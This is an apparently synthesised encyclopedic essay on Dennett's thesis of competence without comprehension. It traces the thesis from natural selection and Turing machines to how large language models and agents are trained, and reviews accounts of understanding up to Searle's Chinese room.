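# Competence without comprehension, from evolved organisms to large language models

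## Background: Dennett's four kinds of minds and how language models are made

Competence without comprehension is the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase for skilled behaviour in things that do not understand what they are doing. A pocket calculator, for example, can divide without understanding division. Competence is the ability to do a task reliably over some range of conditions. Comprehension is understanding what one is doing and why it works. It shows when conditions change, because someone who understands a task can adapt, explain and correct what they are doing.

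Dennett (1942–2024) took his doctorate at Oxford in 1965 and taught for five decades at Tufts University in Massachusetts. He spent most of that time on one problem, which was to explain how people can understand things when their brains are made of cells that understand nothing, without assuming any understanding at the start. His answer drew on Charles Darwin's theory of evolution and the mathematician Alan Turing's account of computing. He took both to show that skill can come before understanding. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the newest case. They do a lot of skilled work, and people disagree about how much of it they understand.

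### Generate and test

Natural selection produces good designs without foresight. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes make offspring differ from one another, regardless of which differences would be useful. Those that happen to have useful differences leave more descendants, which inherit these differences and vary in turn. Dennett described this as a process of generate and test, in which blind variation produces candidates, selection eliminates some of them, and the survivors produce the next round.

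Dennett thought generate-and-test applied well beyond genes. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, traces the idea to a 1975 paper in which Dennett argued that this process must underlie every adaptive improvement, including what an animal learns during its life. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, then sorted minds by where the generating and testing take place. He called the result the Tower of Generate-and-Test, and later also a ladder.

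Darwinian creatures are the simplest of Dennett's four kinds. Natural selection has fixed their behaviour, so it is tested over generations. An individual that does the wrong thing dies or fails to breed, and learns nothing from it. Millipedes are a plausible example. A 2013 review of invertebrate learning, on which Godfrey-Smith relies, lists no demonstration that they learn by association or by trial and error, though perhaps nobody has run the right experiment. Animals that can learn also have plenty of behaviour built in by selection. Beavers, for example, hate the sound of running water and try hard to stop it, which in a river leads them to build a dam. When the ethologist Lars Wilsson played recordings of running water through loudspeakers, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

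A Skinnerian creature, which Dennett named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also learns by trial and reward. Selection has left part of its behaviour open to change and given it reinforcers, internal signals such as pleasure at food or pain at injury. The creature tries one action after another and repeats those that are reinforced. The textbook case is a rat that presses a lever by accident, gets a food pellet, and then presses the lever more often. Bees, crabs and crickets also learn this way. The drawback is that an early error may be fatal.

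Popperian creatures avoid some of those errors by testing actions in their heads first. They are named after the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who said that such a design "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". A chess player does this when she imagines a queen move, sees that it would lose the queen and plays something else. This requires what Dennett called an inner environment, with enough information about the outer one that the actions it favours are usually the ones the real world would reward. He warned against imagining it as a miniature replica of the world. Its representation of a hot stove has to discourage the creature from touching the stove, but doesn't have to burn anything.

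Gregorian creatures have tools that their culture made. Dennett named them after the psychologist Richard Gregory, whose example was a pair of scissors. Scissors took intelligence to design, and anyone who picks them up can immediately do things that would otherwise be slow or impossible. Gregory counted words among such tools, and Dennett considered them the most important because they let each person use what millions of other people have found out. He observed that no hippopotamus could think that it is Tuesday. People can have this thought because others worked out the week and handed down the names of its days.

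The categories are easiest to use if they nest, so that a creature higher up keeps the abilities of those below. A human being blinks at a puff of air, finds out by trial which way a stiff key turns, plans a route in the head and reads a map. Godfrey-Smith adopts this reading, while noting that Dennett mostly wrote as if the categories excluded one another. (Not always: the 1994 lecture calls Gregorian creatures a "sub-sub-subset" of Darwinian ones.)

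Dennett called the ladder "outrageously oversimplified" in 1994. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, a reply to a critic, Dennett (2018) described all four creatures as "just cartoons or caricatures of actual kinds of minds". He added that the cartoons misleadingly make a Skinnerian creature look like a lazy person who knows better but tries everything anyway, and a Popperian creature look like a prudent person who builds models on purpose. Real animals of either sort have no such understanding of their own methods.

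Many animals also fall between the types. A rat that falls ill after eating something with a particular smell may avoid that smell ever after, even if it happened only once. This is much quicker than ordinary trial and error, and it spares the rat some dangerous repetitions, as a Popperian model would. But an experimenter can easily fool the rat, because it relies on the smell and has no wider picture of what makes food bad. Dennett judged the mechanism a simple substitute for a model with more comprehension. Godfrey-Smith adds another type, the Humean creature, which learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. He also concludes from the evidence that learning by trial and error probably evolved several times, on separate branches of the animal tree. Dennett's ladder orders ways of finding good behaviour, and the evolution of animals follows that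 order only loosely.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Since early in his career, Dennett had worked on how to predict a creature's behaviour from outside, which is a separate problem from how the creature comes by that behaviour. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered a person who plays chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances.

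From the physical stance, the player predicts the machine's move by applying the laws of nature to the actual state of its parts. In principle, one could trace the current through every circuit until the machine printed a move. In practice, nobody could manage the calculation, so people use the physical stance mainly for breakdowns. An unplugged computer will not reply, for example, and the player could not learn that by studying its chess program.

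From the design stance, the player ignores the physical make-up of the parts and assumes that each will do its job. Someone who has the program can follow its instructions to work out the machine's reply, provided nothing malfunctions. The parts can be as small as transistors or as large as a routine that proposes strategies. The stance does not require a human designer. One of Dennett's examples is a gardener's prediction that heavy pruning will bring denser foliage. Similarly, one can expect a trained network to do what its training shaped it to do.

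From the intentional stance, the player treats the computer as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. The player assumes that it wants checkmate, knows the rules and the position, and will therefore make the best move available. The player then has to work out what that move is. The prediction can fail if the player is not good enough at chess to find the move, or if a weakness in the program leads it to do something no rational player would. Dennett still thought this stance was a human opponent's best hope, because by 1971 the leading chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

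Dennett thought that doubts about whether the computer really believes anything were misplaced. He defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and the predictions are the same if we speak of stored information and goal specifications instead. One person can use the intentional stance to play against the machine, the design stance to improve its program and the physical stance to repair it.

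### How developers make a chatbot

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The weights are set by a training program, not by hand. The program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

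Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers gather text on the scale of the public web, often trillions of tokens, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. In their textbook, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training maximises as

$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

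where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model can see, and $\Theta$ stands for all the weights. The sum goes up whenever the model gives a higher probability to the token that a writer in fact put there. Nothing in the formula mentions grammar, facts or arithmetic. A model picks these up to the extent that they help it predict. The work takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

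The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers then tune it to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on a smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, which is training that makes rewarded outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with that second model. Another AI model now often rates the answers in place of people.

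For mathematics and programming, developers don't need opinions, because a short program can check whether a sum is right or whether code runs. In one widely used method, the model produces several answers to the same problem, the program scores each one, and training adjusts the model's weights to favour the answers that scored better than the rest. Models trained this way learn to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Van Duijn and colleagues cite R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came to spend more time on problems and to re-examine its first approach, although nobody had programmed it to do either.

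After training, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model again. The textbook describes the model as a function, $f(p) \rightarrow a$, that takes a prompt $p$ and returns an answer $a$. It retains nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot can refer back to a user's earlier remark only because the surrounding software supplies the earlier conversation again with each new message. The text that the model can take in at one time is its context. A few worked examples in the prompt will often get a model to do a task it would otherwise get wrong, without changing any weights. Software can also save notes to a file and paste them into later conversations, so a chatbot can use in June what its user mentioned in May, even if its weights haven't changed.

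### Agents, and where things stand in late 2026

An agent is a language model and a program, the harness, that calls it repeatedly. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. The model replies with an action, which the harness carries out. The harness then adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this cycle until the task is done or something stops it. On longer tasks, the harness also manages the notes.

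As of late 2026, such agents can finish long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines the usual version as the time humans take to complete software tasks that a model solves with 50% probability. A model with a five-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time on work that takes a person five hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model can run. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the leader in January, and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few very long tasks to test with.

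In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, Fithian reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was far easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

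Models have improved fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer, because reinforcement learning is easiest to apply there. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that call for judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

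## Evolution and computing as skill without understanding: Dennett's argument

In 1868 Robert Beverly MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, complained that in the theory of natural selection "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer". He said the theory's fundamental principle was that, to make a perfect machine, "it is not requisite to know how to make it". He called this a "strange inversion of reasoning" because it put ignorance in the place of wisdom. In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, Dennett (2009) accepted this description but rejected the criticism. Before Darwin, people had assumed that design comes from a mind greater than anything it makes, whereas in Darwin's theory design arises from things with no mind at all.

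Dennett found the same inversion in Turing's work. Borrowing MacKenzie's phrasing, he wrote that a perfect and beautiful computing machine need not know what arithmetic is. Thousands of clerks, many of them women, once worked as "computers", calculating tables for navigation and gunnery, and they knew what arithmetic was. In 1936 Turing showed that the work did not require this knowledge. Dennett developed the parallel in *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* (2012), an essay for *The Atlantic*, and in *Turing's Strange Inversion of Reasoning* (2013), and it is central to his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017).

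### Adding without arithmetic

Suppose a clerk has to add 47 and 38. If she understands arithmetic, she knows that 47 means four tens and seven ones, and that seven ones and eight ones make another ten with five left over. She can explain why she carries a one. If she wrote 715 by mistake, she would see that it was far too big.

Suppose she now has a card with 200 lines, one for every pair of digits with and without a carry. The line for 7 and 8 with no carry reads "write 5 and carry". The line for 4 and 3 with a carry reads "write 8". She works from right to left and gets 85, without needing to know what a ten is. Suppose we then replace the ten digits with ten unfamiliar squiggles, both on the card and in the sums. She now has no idea that her job concerns numbers, but her answers are as reliable as before.

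She still has to recognise the squiggles and keep her place. Turing broke these abilities down too. People have trouble telling 99999999999 from 9999999999 at a glance, so he limited how many symbols the computer may view at once and split longer comparisons into several short ones. This leaves only the symbol in view and what Turing called the computer's "state of mind", which can be just a record of which instructions apply next. If we write the numbers as tally strokes, five instructions are enough to add them. The machine looks at one square of a paper tape at a time and starts at the left in state A.

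| State | Symbol in view | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stroke | move one square right | A |
| A | plus sign | replace it with a stroke, move right | B |
| B | stroke | move one square right | B |
| B | blank | move one square left | C |
| C | stroke | erase it | stop |

The machine starts with three strokes, a plus sign and two strokes. It changes the plus sign to a stroke, making six in a row, then moves to the end, erases one stroke and stops after eight steps, leaving five. The same table adds any two whole numbers, though it contains no reference to numbers or sums.

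However, the person who wrote the table knew what addition was. Turing's result shows that whoever does the work need not understand it, but the skill could still come from the designer's understanding. Dennett raised this problem himself, asking whether it left Turing "in the God role". He also quoted the physicist Roger Penrose, who doubted that natural selection alone could evolve algorithms able to judge whether other algorithms are valid. Dennett replied that a computer can learn and redesign itself until it far surpasses its original designer. In the 2017 book he added that Turing was himself "one of the twigs on the Tree of Life", so his understanding also came from a process without understanding. This second reply works only if Darwin was right, which is why Dennett needed both inversions.

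### The argument from natural selection

Set out in steps, the Darwinian half of the case runs as follows.

1. Natural selection produces behaviour that suits organisms to their surroundings.
2. There is a reason why such behaviour is good design, namely what it contributes to survival and reproduction.
3. Nobody has to represent that reason. The organism need not, and natural selection has no mind to do it with.
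4. So an organism can be competent without comprehending what it does.

A newly hatched cuckoo pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. It gets more food without rivals, but the chick has, in Dennett's phrase, no "Need to Know" this. Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale, meaning that it explains why a trait or behaviour is good design although nobody need have thought of it. His other example is the food sieve that a caddis fly larva uses to catch its meals in running water, which closely resembles a lobster trap. The makers of lobster traps can explain their design, and a patent application for one sets out the reasons. Much the same reasons explain the sieve's design, but they are not in the larva's brain, and they were not anywhere else until biologists worked them out.

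Dennett thought such reasons had a beginning. The philosopher Joseph Rouse quotes his account from a 2014 chapter in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*. The lifeless world already had cycles, such as tides, seasons and thousands of repeating chemical reactions. Membranes then protected some of the chemical cycles from chance collisions, and some things began to persist or reproduce better than the alternatives. From then on, Dennett held, there were reasons why their parts were arranged one way rather than another.

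The conclusion in step 4 is only about what is possible, so a few clear cases are enough to establish it, and nature has many. The most famous is the digger wasp, which can get stuck repeating a routine that no longer serves its purpose. Human digestion is another, since people digest food without needing to understand how. Even the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who rejected Dennett's overall project, granted in his 2017 review of the book for The New York Review of Books that competence without comprehension is obvious in bacteria and trees and common in humans.

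### Comprehension as an effect of competence

Dennett's larger thesis was that, in the history of life, comprehension is an effect of competence. He held that comprehension consists of competences and comes in degrees. In the 2017 book he wrote that it arises from "uncomprehending competences compounded over time into ever more competent—and hence comprehending—systems". Schools assume the reverse, and they frown on rote learning and expect pupils to become competent by comprehending. Dennett thought this was almost always the right policy for human beings.

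In his 2012 essay, Dennett explains the compounding with the word "sorta". A computer's processor doesn't really understand addition, but it sorta does, in the minimal sense that it reliably adds when instructed to. At higher levels, the operating system sorta understands that it is checking for errors, and a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. At each level, the designer can take the abilities of the level below for granted and build something cleverer out of them. Eventually, Dennett held, the parts are capable enough to form something that deserves to be called comprehending. He saw no principled line at which this happens, just as there was no first mammal because animals became mammals gradually.

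None of the larger thesis follows from the cuckoo chick, which shows that skill can exist without understanding but not that understanding is made up of such skills. Someone could accept every example of unthinking skill and still hold that understanding needs a further ingredient, as John Searle and Ned Block did in different ways. The parts of the thesis are also independent of one another. Understanding might come in degrees, for instance, and still be the source of skill rather than its effect.

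Dennett therefore needed further arguments, and his best one is an analogy with life. Every living cell depends on proteins that carry cargo, proofread copies of DNA, and cut and join molecules. None of these proteins is alive, yet together they make up something that is. Dennett asked, "why should comprehension itself be the lone exception?" The analogy is a good reason to expect comprehension to have parts that don't comprehend, especially since no single brain cell understands anything. But it doesn't give us a way to distinguish arrangements of parts that comprehend from those that merely perform. Dennett also wrote that as a machine's competence grows, the claim that it has no comprehension at all "sounds less and less persuasive". That is much weaker evidence, because a good enough fake would also make the claim sound less persuasive.

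### Termites, Gaudí and a child's first words

Dennett's favourite illustration was the mound of the Australian cathedral termite. Tufts Now's *Why Are There Minds* (2017) describes how the mound regulates the temperature and gases of the colony below, though no termite knows this. Dennett said there is "no architect termite". The mound results from each insect doing what natural selection has built it to do. He compared it with Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, the Sagrada Família, which looks remarkably similar. In an interview excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Evolution of the mind* (2017), he said the church had "a charismatic boss who thought it out in advance". There are reasons for the shapes of both structures, but only Gaudí understood the reasons for what he was building.

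The comparison supports the claim that skill can exist without understanding about as well as any example could, because the two structures look alike and only one needed an architect. Dennett recognised that it also raises a problem his larger thesis has to solve. Gaudí's brain was made of cells that understood churches no better than a termite understands ventilation. If he was a physical object, then parts without understanding can make up an architect. But a termite colony is also made of such parts, and it doesn't understand architecture, so something about how the parts are arranged must make the difference.

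Dennett's candidate was language, the chief tool of his Gregorian creatures. Words pass reliably even through speakers who are only parroting them, so small improvements can accumulate. Dennett compared this to the history of the straightedge. A toolmaker needs an earlier straightedge to copy, but the first ones were crude, and the edges became almost perfectly straight over generations. In his view, comprehension likewise did not have to be complete at the start.

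Children are a better test because one can watch them begin to comprehend. Dennett wrote that a small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" sorta understands her own sentence, just as he sorta understood E=mc². She knows who Daddy is but may know very little about what doctors do. In his 2018 reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett wrote that children gradually learn to use words, come to notice that they are using them, and adjust their meanings to match other people's, mostly without being aware of it. He concluded that shared comprehension is "an effect of linguistic practice, not a prerequisite".

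*Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (Clatterbuck, 2018) shows how a word could be useful before its user understands it. A learner who keeps hearing "hammer" may start to notice that those situations all involve a thing of a certain shape that joins pieces of wood. Someone who barely knows what a hammer is can also say the word to a carpenter and get the wood joined better than they could have imagined.

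This supports the claims that comprehension comes in degrees and can follow skill, but it doesn't show that practice with words is enough to produce comprehension. Clatterbuck points out that bonobos and dogs are also surrounded by human speech and get far less out of it than children do. Children must bring something that these animals lack, and it is an open question whether that is already a kind of comprehension.

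### The null hypothesis, and Clatterbuck's question

Dennett therefore recommended starting from the null hypothesis that an animal doing something clever lacks human-level comprehension, and giving this up only if the evidence requires it. The primatologist Frans de Waal had argued that if chimpanzees behave socially as we do, the simplest assumption is that similar psychological processes are at work. Dennett agreed that this assumption was the simplest and was attractive, but thought it wise to set it aside because competence without comprehension is everywhere in nature, and comprehension is patchy even in human beings.

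Clatterbuck calls the rule "Dennett's Canon", after the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's rule against explaining an action by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would do. She observes that evolutionary theory alone doesn't settle the matter. Close relatives usually share traits, which favours de Waal. But people differ from other apes in language, tool use, causal reasoning and much else, and a single major change in the human line might explain these differences more simply than a separate change for each.

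The canon also needs careful handling because, in Dennett's own view, parts that understand nothing ultimately explain everything Gaudí did. If we refused to credit a creature with comprehension whenever such parts could explain its performance, we could not credit Gaudí with it either. The useful question is whether a fixed routine would explain the behaviour, or whether the creature adapts and corrects itself in ways that a fixed routine would not.

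Clatterbuck's main challenge concerns how minds got from one kind to the next, for example from Skinnerian to Popperian. The world rewards or punishes what a Skinnerian creature does. But a Popperian creature gets neither when it only imagines an action, and Dennett denied that it has an inner judge who understands the options. Clatterbuck therefore asks, "what is selecting among the outputs of the model?"

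Dennett admitted that he had skimped on this and offered a sketch. He suggested that in simple Popperian creatures, each option immediately arouses an attractive or repellent feeling, a "premonitory 'smell'", and that these feelings rank the options. The rat that avoids a food's odour after one bout of illness is an extreme case of this mechanism. People have it too, and many thinkers reject a hypothesis before examining it because they dislike its smell. The sketch answers the question as Clatterbuck posed it, since earlier selection and learning can set up the feelings without anyone making a judgment. Dennett did not present it as a tested theory, and he cited no experiment that would distinguish it from others.

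She raised a similar difficulty about language. If words made human comprehension possible, people must have been able to benefit from words before they had it. But words are useful only among cooperative people who use them consistently, and many of the most useful ones stand for abstract relations, which other primates may be unable to represent. Lloyd Morgan held in 1882 that language alone had made human thought possible, but by 1894 he had changed his mind and thought that a grasp of relations must have come first.

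Dennett replied that cooperation and joint attention could have evolved together with language rather than before it, starting from crude imitation of the kind that sustains traditions in other species. He guessed that only humans took this path because something about our ancestors' social life favoured labels for things that offer several kinds of opportunity, as well as simple signals such as alarm calls. He didn't address the argument about relations, which is harder for him to answer. If our ancestors already grasped abstract relations before they had words, then some comprehension came before language, and other animals might have some too.

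### Are the reasons real?

Step 2 of the argument, the claim that an adaptation has a reason, has drawn the most criticism. One objection, from the blog New Savanna (2015), is that free-floating rationales are redundant, because once a biologist has described the pattern of behaviour and its evolution, adding a rationale makes nothing more predictable. Dennett answered that biologists need to know what an organ is for before they can judge how well it works. An eye has a mass and a density, but we can call it reliable only if we take its job to be seeing. We can then measure an eagle's eyesight independently, which avoids circular reasoning.

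Jerry Fodor, a philosopher at Rutgers University, had a deeper objection. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor (2008) argued that when two traits always occur together, the theory of natural selection cannot determine which one was selected for. If all the small black things in the air around a frog are flies, then a frog that snaps at small black things eats exactly as well as one that snaps at flies. A human breeder's intentions can settle such a question. If Granny breeds zinnias to sell, she is selecting for market value, even if the flowers that sell best also have the most elaborate roots, because the money is what she has in mind. Natural selection has no intentions. General laws about which traits win could have settled the question instead, but Fodor thought there were none, since whether it helps to be big, green or clever depends on the surrounding circumstances. He also rejected appeals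 to what Mother Nature wants, because she does not exist and so cannot cause anything.

Fodor had made much the same case in the *London Review of Books* the year before, and two Cambridge philosophers replied in its *Letters* (2007). Simon Blackburn pointed out that animals with eyes carry a little extra weight because of the proteins in their eyeballs. Only the sensitivity to light gives them an advantage, so selection was for that and not for the weight. Tim Lewens, following the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, said that there is selection for a trait when having it causes success in survival and reproduction. If we dyed polar bears green and they did just as well, we would have evidence that their whiteness was a by-product of something else, such as warm fur.

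Fodor answered in the London Review of Books that people can do such experiments but natural selection can't: "Selection doesn't focus: it just happens." This is true, but Blackburn and Lewens don't need selection to focus. If a flood brings down a bridge, the collapse was caused by the water's force and not its colour, whether or not anyone was there to tell them apart. Fodor came close to granting the point in a note to *Against Darwinism*. Sober had imagined a sieve with round holes and a batch of pebbles in which all the round ones are red. Only red pebbles get through, but Fodor accepted that the sieve sorts by shape, because of how it works. He replied that the sieve, unlike natural selection, involves no competition, but it is hard to see why that should matter.

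Fodor's objection does show that free-floating rationales are coarse. Lewens conceded that his test cannot distinguish being white from matching the snow, since polar bears match the snow by being white. Rouse takes this further. A bee that has navigated by the sun for days will accept in its place a green triangle many times the sun's apparent size. When a prairie dog dives into its hole at the shadow of a child's kite, we can say that it mistook the kite for a predator or that it is easily spooked, and nothing in its behaviour shows which is right. Rouse concludes that organisms do have purposes, but that these are too indeterminate to count as reasons in the full sense, which came with language.

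Dennett accepted the indeterminacy and applied it to people too. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a drinks machine built to detect American quarters and then shipped to Panama, where a quarter-balboa coin has the same size and weight. Dennett thought that whether the machine's coin-accepting state still meant "US quarter" depended on whether someone had picked the machine for its new job, and that there was no deeper fact to find. Fodor thought the case irrelevant, because a machine has only the meaning we give it, whereas there is always a fact about what a person means. Dennett held that the same rules apply to machines and people. In *Granny versus mother nature*, his reply to *Against Darwinism*, he wrote that the chief beauty of Darwin's vision is that it explains how meaning can come, in small steps, "out of the meaningless".

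Even some of Dennett's allies reject what this defense of free-floating rationales implies. Ruth Millikan, who also explains minds by natural selection, objects in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that Dennett makes the intentional stance more basic than the design stance, so that there is always some freedom in how we interpret nature's purposes. That puts his rationales closer to metaphor than his talk of discovering them suggests.

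Step 4 can stand without any appeal to reasons in nature, because the cuckoo chick still gets rid of its rivals without knowing what it is doing. The larger thesis depends more on such reasons, because Dennett described human comprehension as the ability to represent reasons that had been at work in nature all along. If there were none, he would need a different account of what people came to understand.

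### Does Dennett explain understanding away?

Nagel's review criticizes Dennett's account of consciousness. Dennett held that consciousness is a "user-illusion", like the folder icons on a computer screen, which are useful although nothing inside the machine looks like a folder. When Nagel looks at the American flag, it seems to him that there are red stripes in his visual field. According to Dennett, a process in Nagel's visual cortex makes him believe this, and there are no actual stripes in his mind. Nagel answered that an illusion is itself a conscious experience, so consciousness can't be an illusion. He thought Dennett was denying something obvious to save the doctrine that everything is physical.

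Dennett's book has a partial answer. He wrote that the contents of a user-illusion are versions of real patterns, "not mere fictions". A folder icon is a poor picture of what is on the disk, but the files exist, and dragging the icon to the bin deletes them. In the same way, explaining how Gaudí's brain cells produced his designs would not mean that he didn't understand them.

Nagel objects to Dennett's treatment of experience, and his objection applies to comprehension only if understanding requires experience. If comprehension consists of adapting, explaining and correcting, one could agree with Nagel about the red stripes and with Dennett about Gaudí. Someone who thinks real understanding must be conscious will say that accumulating competences never produces it. Dennett wrote in 2012 that such people are "sure in their bones" that no amount of further building will produce the real thing,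 but this describes their conviction and doesn't refute it.

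## What comprehension adds to competence, and how one could tell

The clerk who adds with a card of 200 lines is as reliable as one who understands arithmetic, as long as the card is correct and the task stays the same. If a misprint changes the line for 7 and 8 from "write 5 and carry" to "write 6 and carry", she will get 86 every time she adds 47 and 38, and she will have no way to suspect the error. If the figures are minutes, she will still write 85, although the right answer is 1 hour 25 minutes because minutes carry at sixty. A clerk who understands addition could catch the misprint and work out the rule for minutes without a new card.

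Hardly anyone disputes that comprehension makes this difference. People disagree about whether adapting and correcting are the comprehension itself, result from something inside the clerk, or could happen without any comprehension.

### Three accounts of understanding

On the ability account, understanding something means being able to do certain things with it. In the philosopher Alison Hills's version, someone who understands why a thing is so has "cognitive control" over the reasons for it. Such a person can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and draw a slightly different conclusion from slightly different reasons. Someone who understands why lakes freeze from the top can say that it is because ice floats, and can also work out what would happen if ice sank.

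Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, turn this kind of account into a test. They point out that nobody simply understands. People understand arithmetic, or magnetism, or Buddhism. They therefore represent a subject as a set of questions, each with some probability of coming up, and a rule $S$ that scores every answer between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". "I don't know" may score well on an unsolved problem and very badly on 1 + 1. A system that gives the answer $\mathrm{ans}(q)$ to question $q$ understands the subject if

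$$\mathbb{E}\,[S(q,\mathrm{ans}(q))] \ge PG \quad \text{and} \quad P\,[S(q,\mathrm{ans}(q)) = 0] \le RID$$

Here $PG$ is a passing grade, such as 0.7, and $RID$ is a tiny allowance for ridiculous answers, such as 0.001. The second condition matches how examiners think, since they forgive a student who gets the year of Waterloo wrong but not one who thinks the Romans defeated Napoleon there.

Checking that condition takes many questions. To be 95% sure that ridiculous answers come up less than once in a thousand questions, an examiner would have to ask about 3,000 random questions and get no ridiculous answers, since $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose asking for explanations instead. A pupil who explains how carrying works has in effect answered many sums that the examiner never set. Lombrozo's *The structure and function of explanations* supports this link by reviewing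 psychological evidence that explaining something helps people to generalise from it.

On the inner-model account, understanding a subject means having and using an internal model that matches the subject's structure. Imagine two delivery drivers, one who has memorised fifty routes turn by turn and another who has a map of the town in her head. They drive the fifty routes equally well until a bridge closes. Then only the second driver can find a detour, because her map represents how the streets connect. The inner-model account also explains why the abilities involved in understanding tend to occur together, which the ability account does not.

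Its weakness is the word "matches", which Leyton-Brown and Shoham complain nobody has defined well enough to apply. With enough freedom in choosing the correspondence, one can match almost anything to anything. A partial answer is to require that the system rely on the model. If someone persuades the driver that Mill Street is now one-way, her routes should change wherever Mill Street matters and nowhere else. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) apply the same standard to neural networks. Researchers can often read information from a network's internal activity even when that information doesn't affect the output, so they have to alter it and see whether the behaviour changes.

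On the meaning account, comprehension requires that the symbols mean something to whoever uses them, or that the user experiences understanding them. Neither abilities nor a matching structure is enough, and no behaviour guarantees that either condition is met. John Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument for this view.

### What comprehension is not

Comprehension is not the same as consciousness. A passenger can be wide awake on a plane and have no idea what keeps it in the air, so consciousness is not enough for comprehension. Whether it is necessary is disputed, and a definition of comprehension should leave that question open.

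A single success or failure doesn't show whether somebody understands. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a sentence still knows English. Chomsky held that people have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, although boredom, poor memory and death prevent them from fully using it. Dennett's "competence" doesn't require knowledge, but the same caution applies. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that people who compare humans with machines often forget this, and treat a machine's failure on an unfair test as evidence that it lacks an ability. Millière and Buckner add that success can mislead too, because a model may have been trained on the test questions or may rely on a superficial pattern that happens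 to go with the right answers.

The third mistake is to confuse comprehension with reciting an explanation. A pupil can repeat that hot air rises because it is less dense and still be unable to say why a hot-air balloon lifts less on a hot day. Conversely, adults often pick out the right explanation from several that are nearly right when they could not have produced it themselves.

In 1950 Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and tries to tell which is which. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, recalls that Turing compared it to an oral examination, which reveals whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". The result depends a lot on how the examiner questions the candidate. Dennett distinguished "friendly conversation" from "aggressive probing", and a recited explanation can easily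 survive friendly conversation.

### Searle's Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions eating. Some researchers concluded that the programs understood the stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) asked what it would be like to do the program's work himself.

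Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing he can't read and a set of rules in English for matching characters by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass characters back. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger. A computer running the program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that it understands nothing either.

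He later reduced the argument to three premises, which Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, reproduced in order to attack them.

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shape, which is syntax.
2. Syntax is not enough to give symbols a meaning, which is semantics.
3. Minds have contents that mean something.

It follows that running a program, whatever the program, is not enough for having a mind. The story of the room illustrates the second premise. Searle thought that the brain is a machine that can think, because of its physical powers and not because of any program it might be running.

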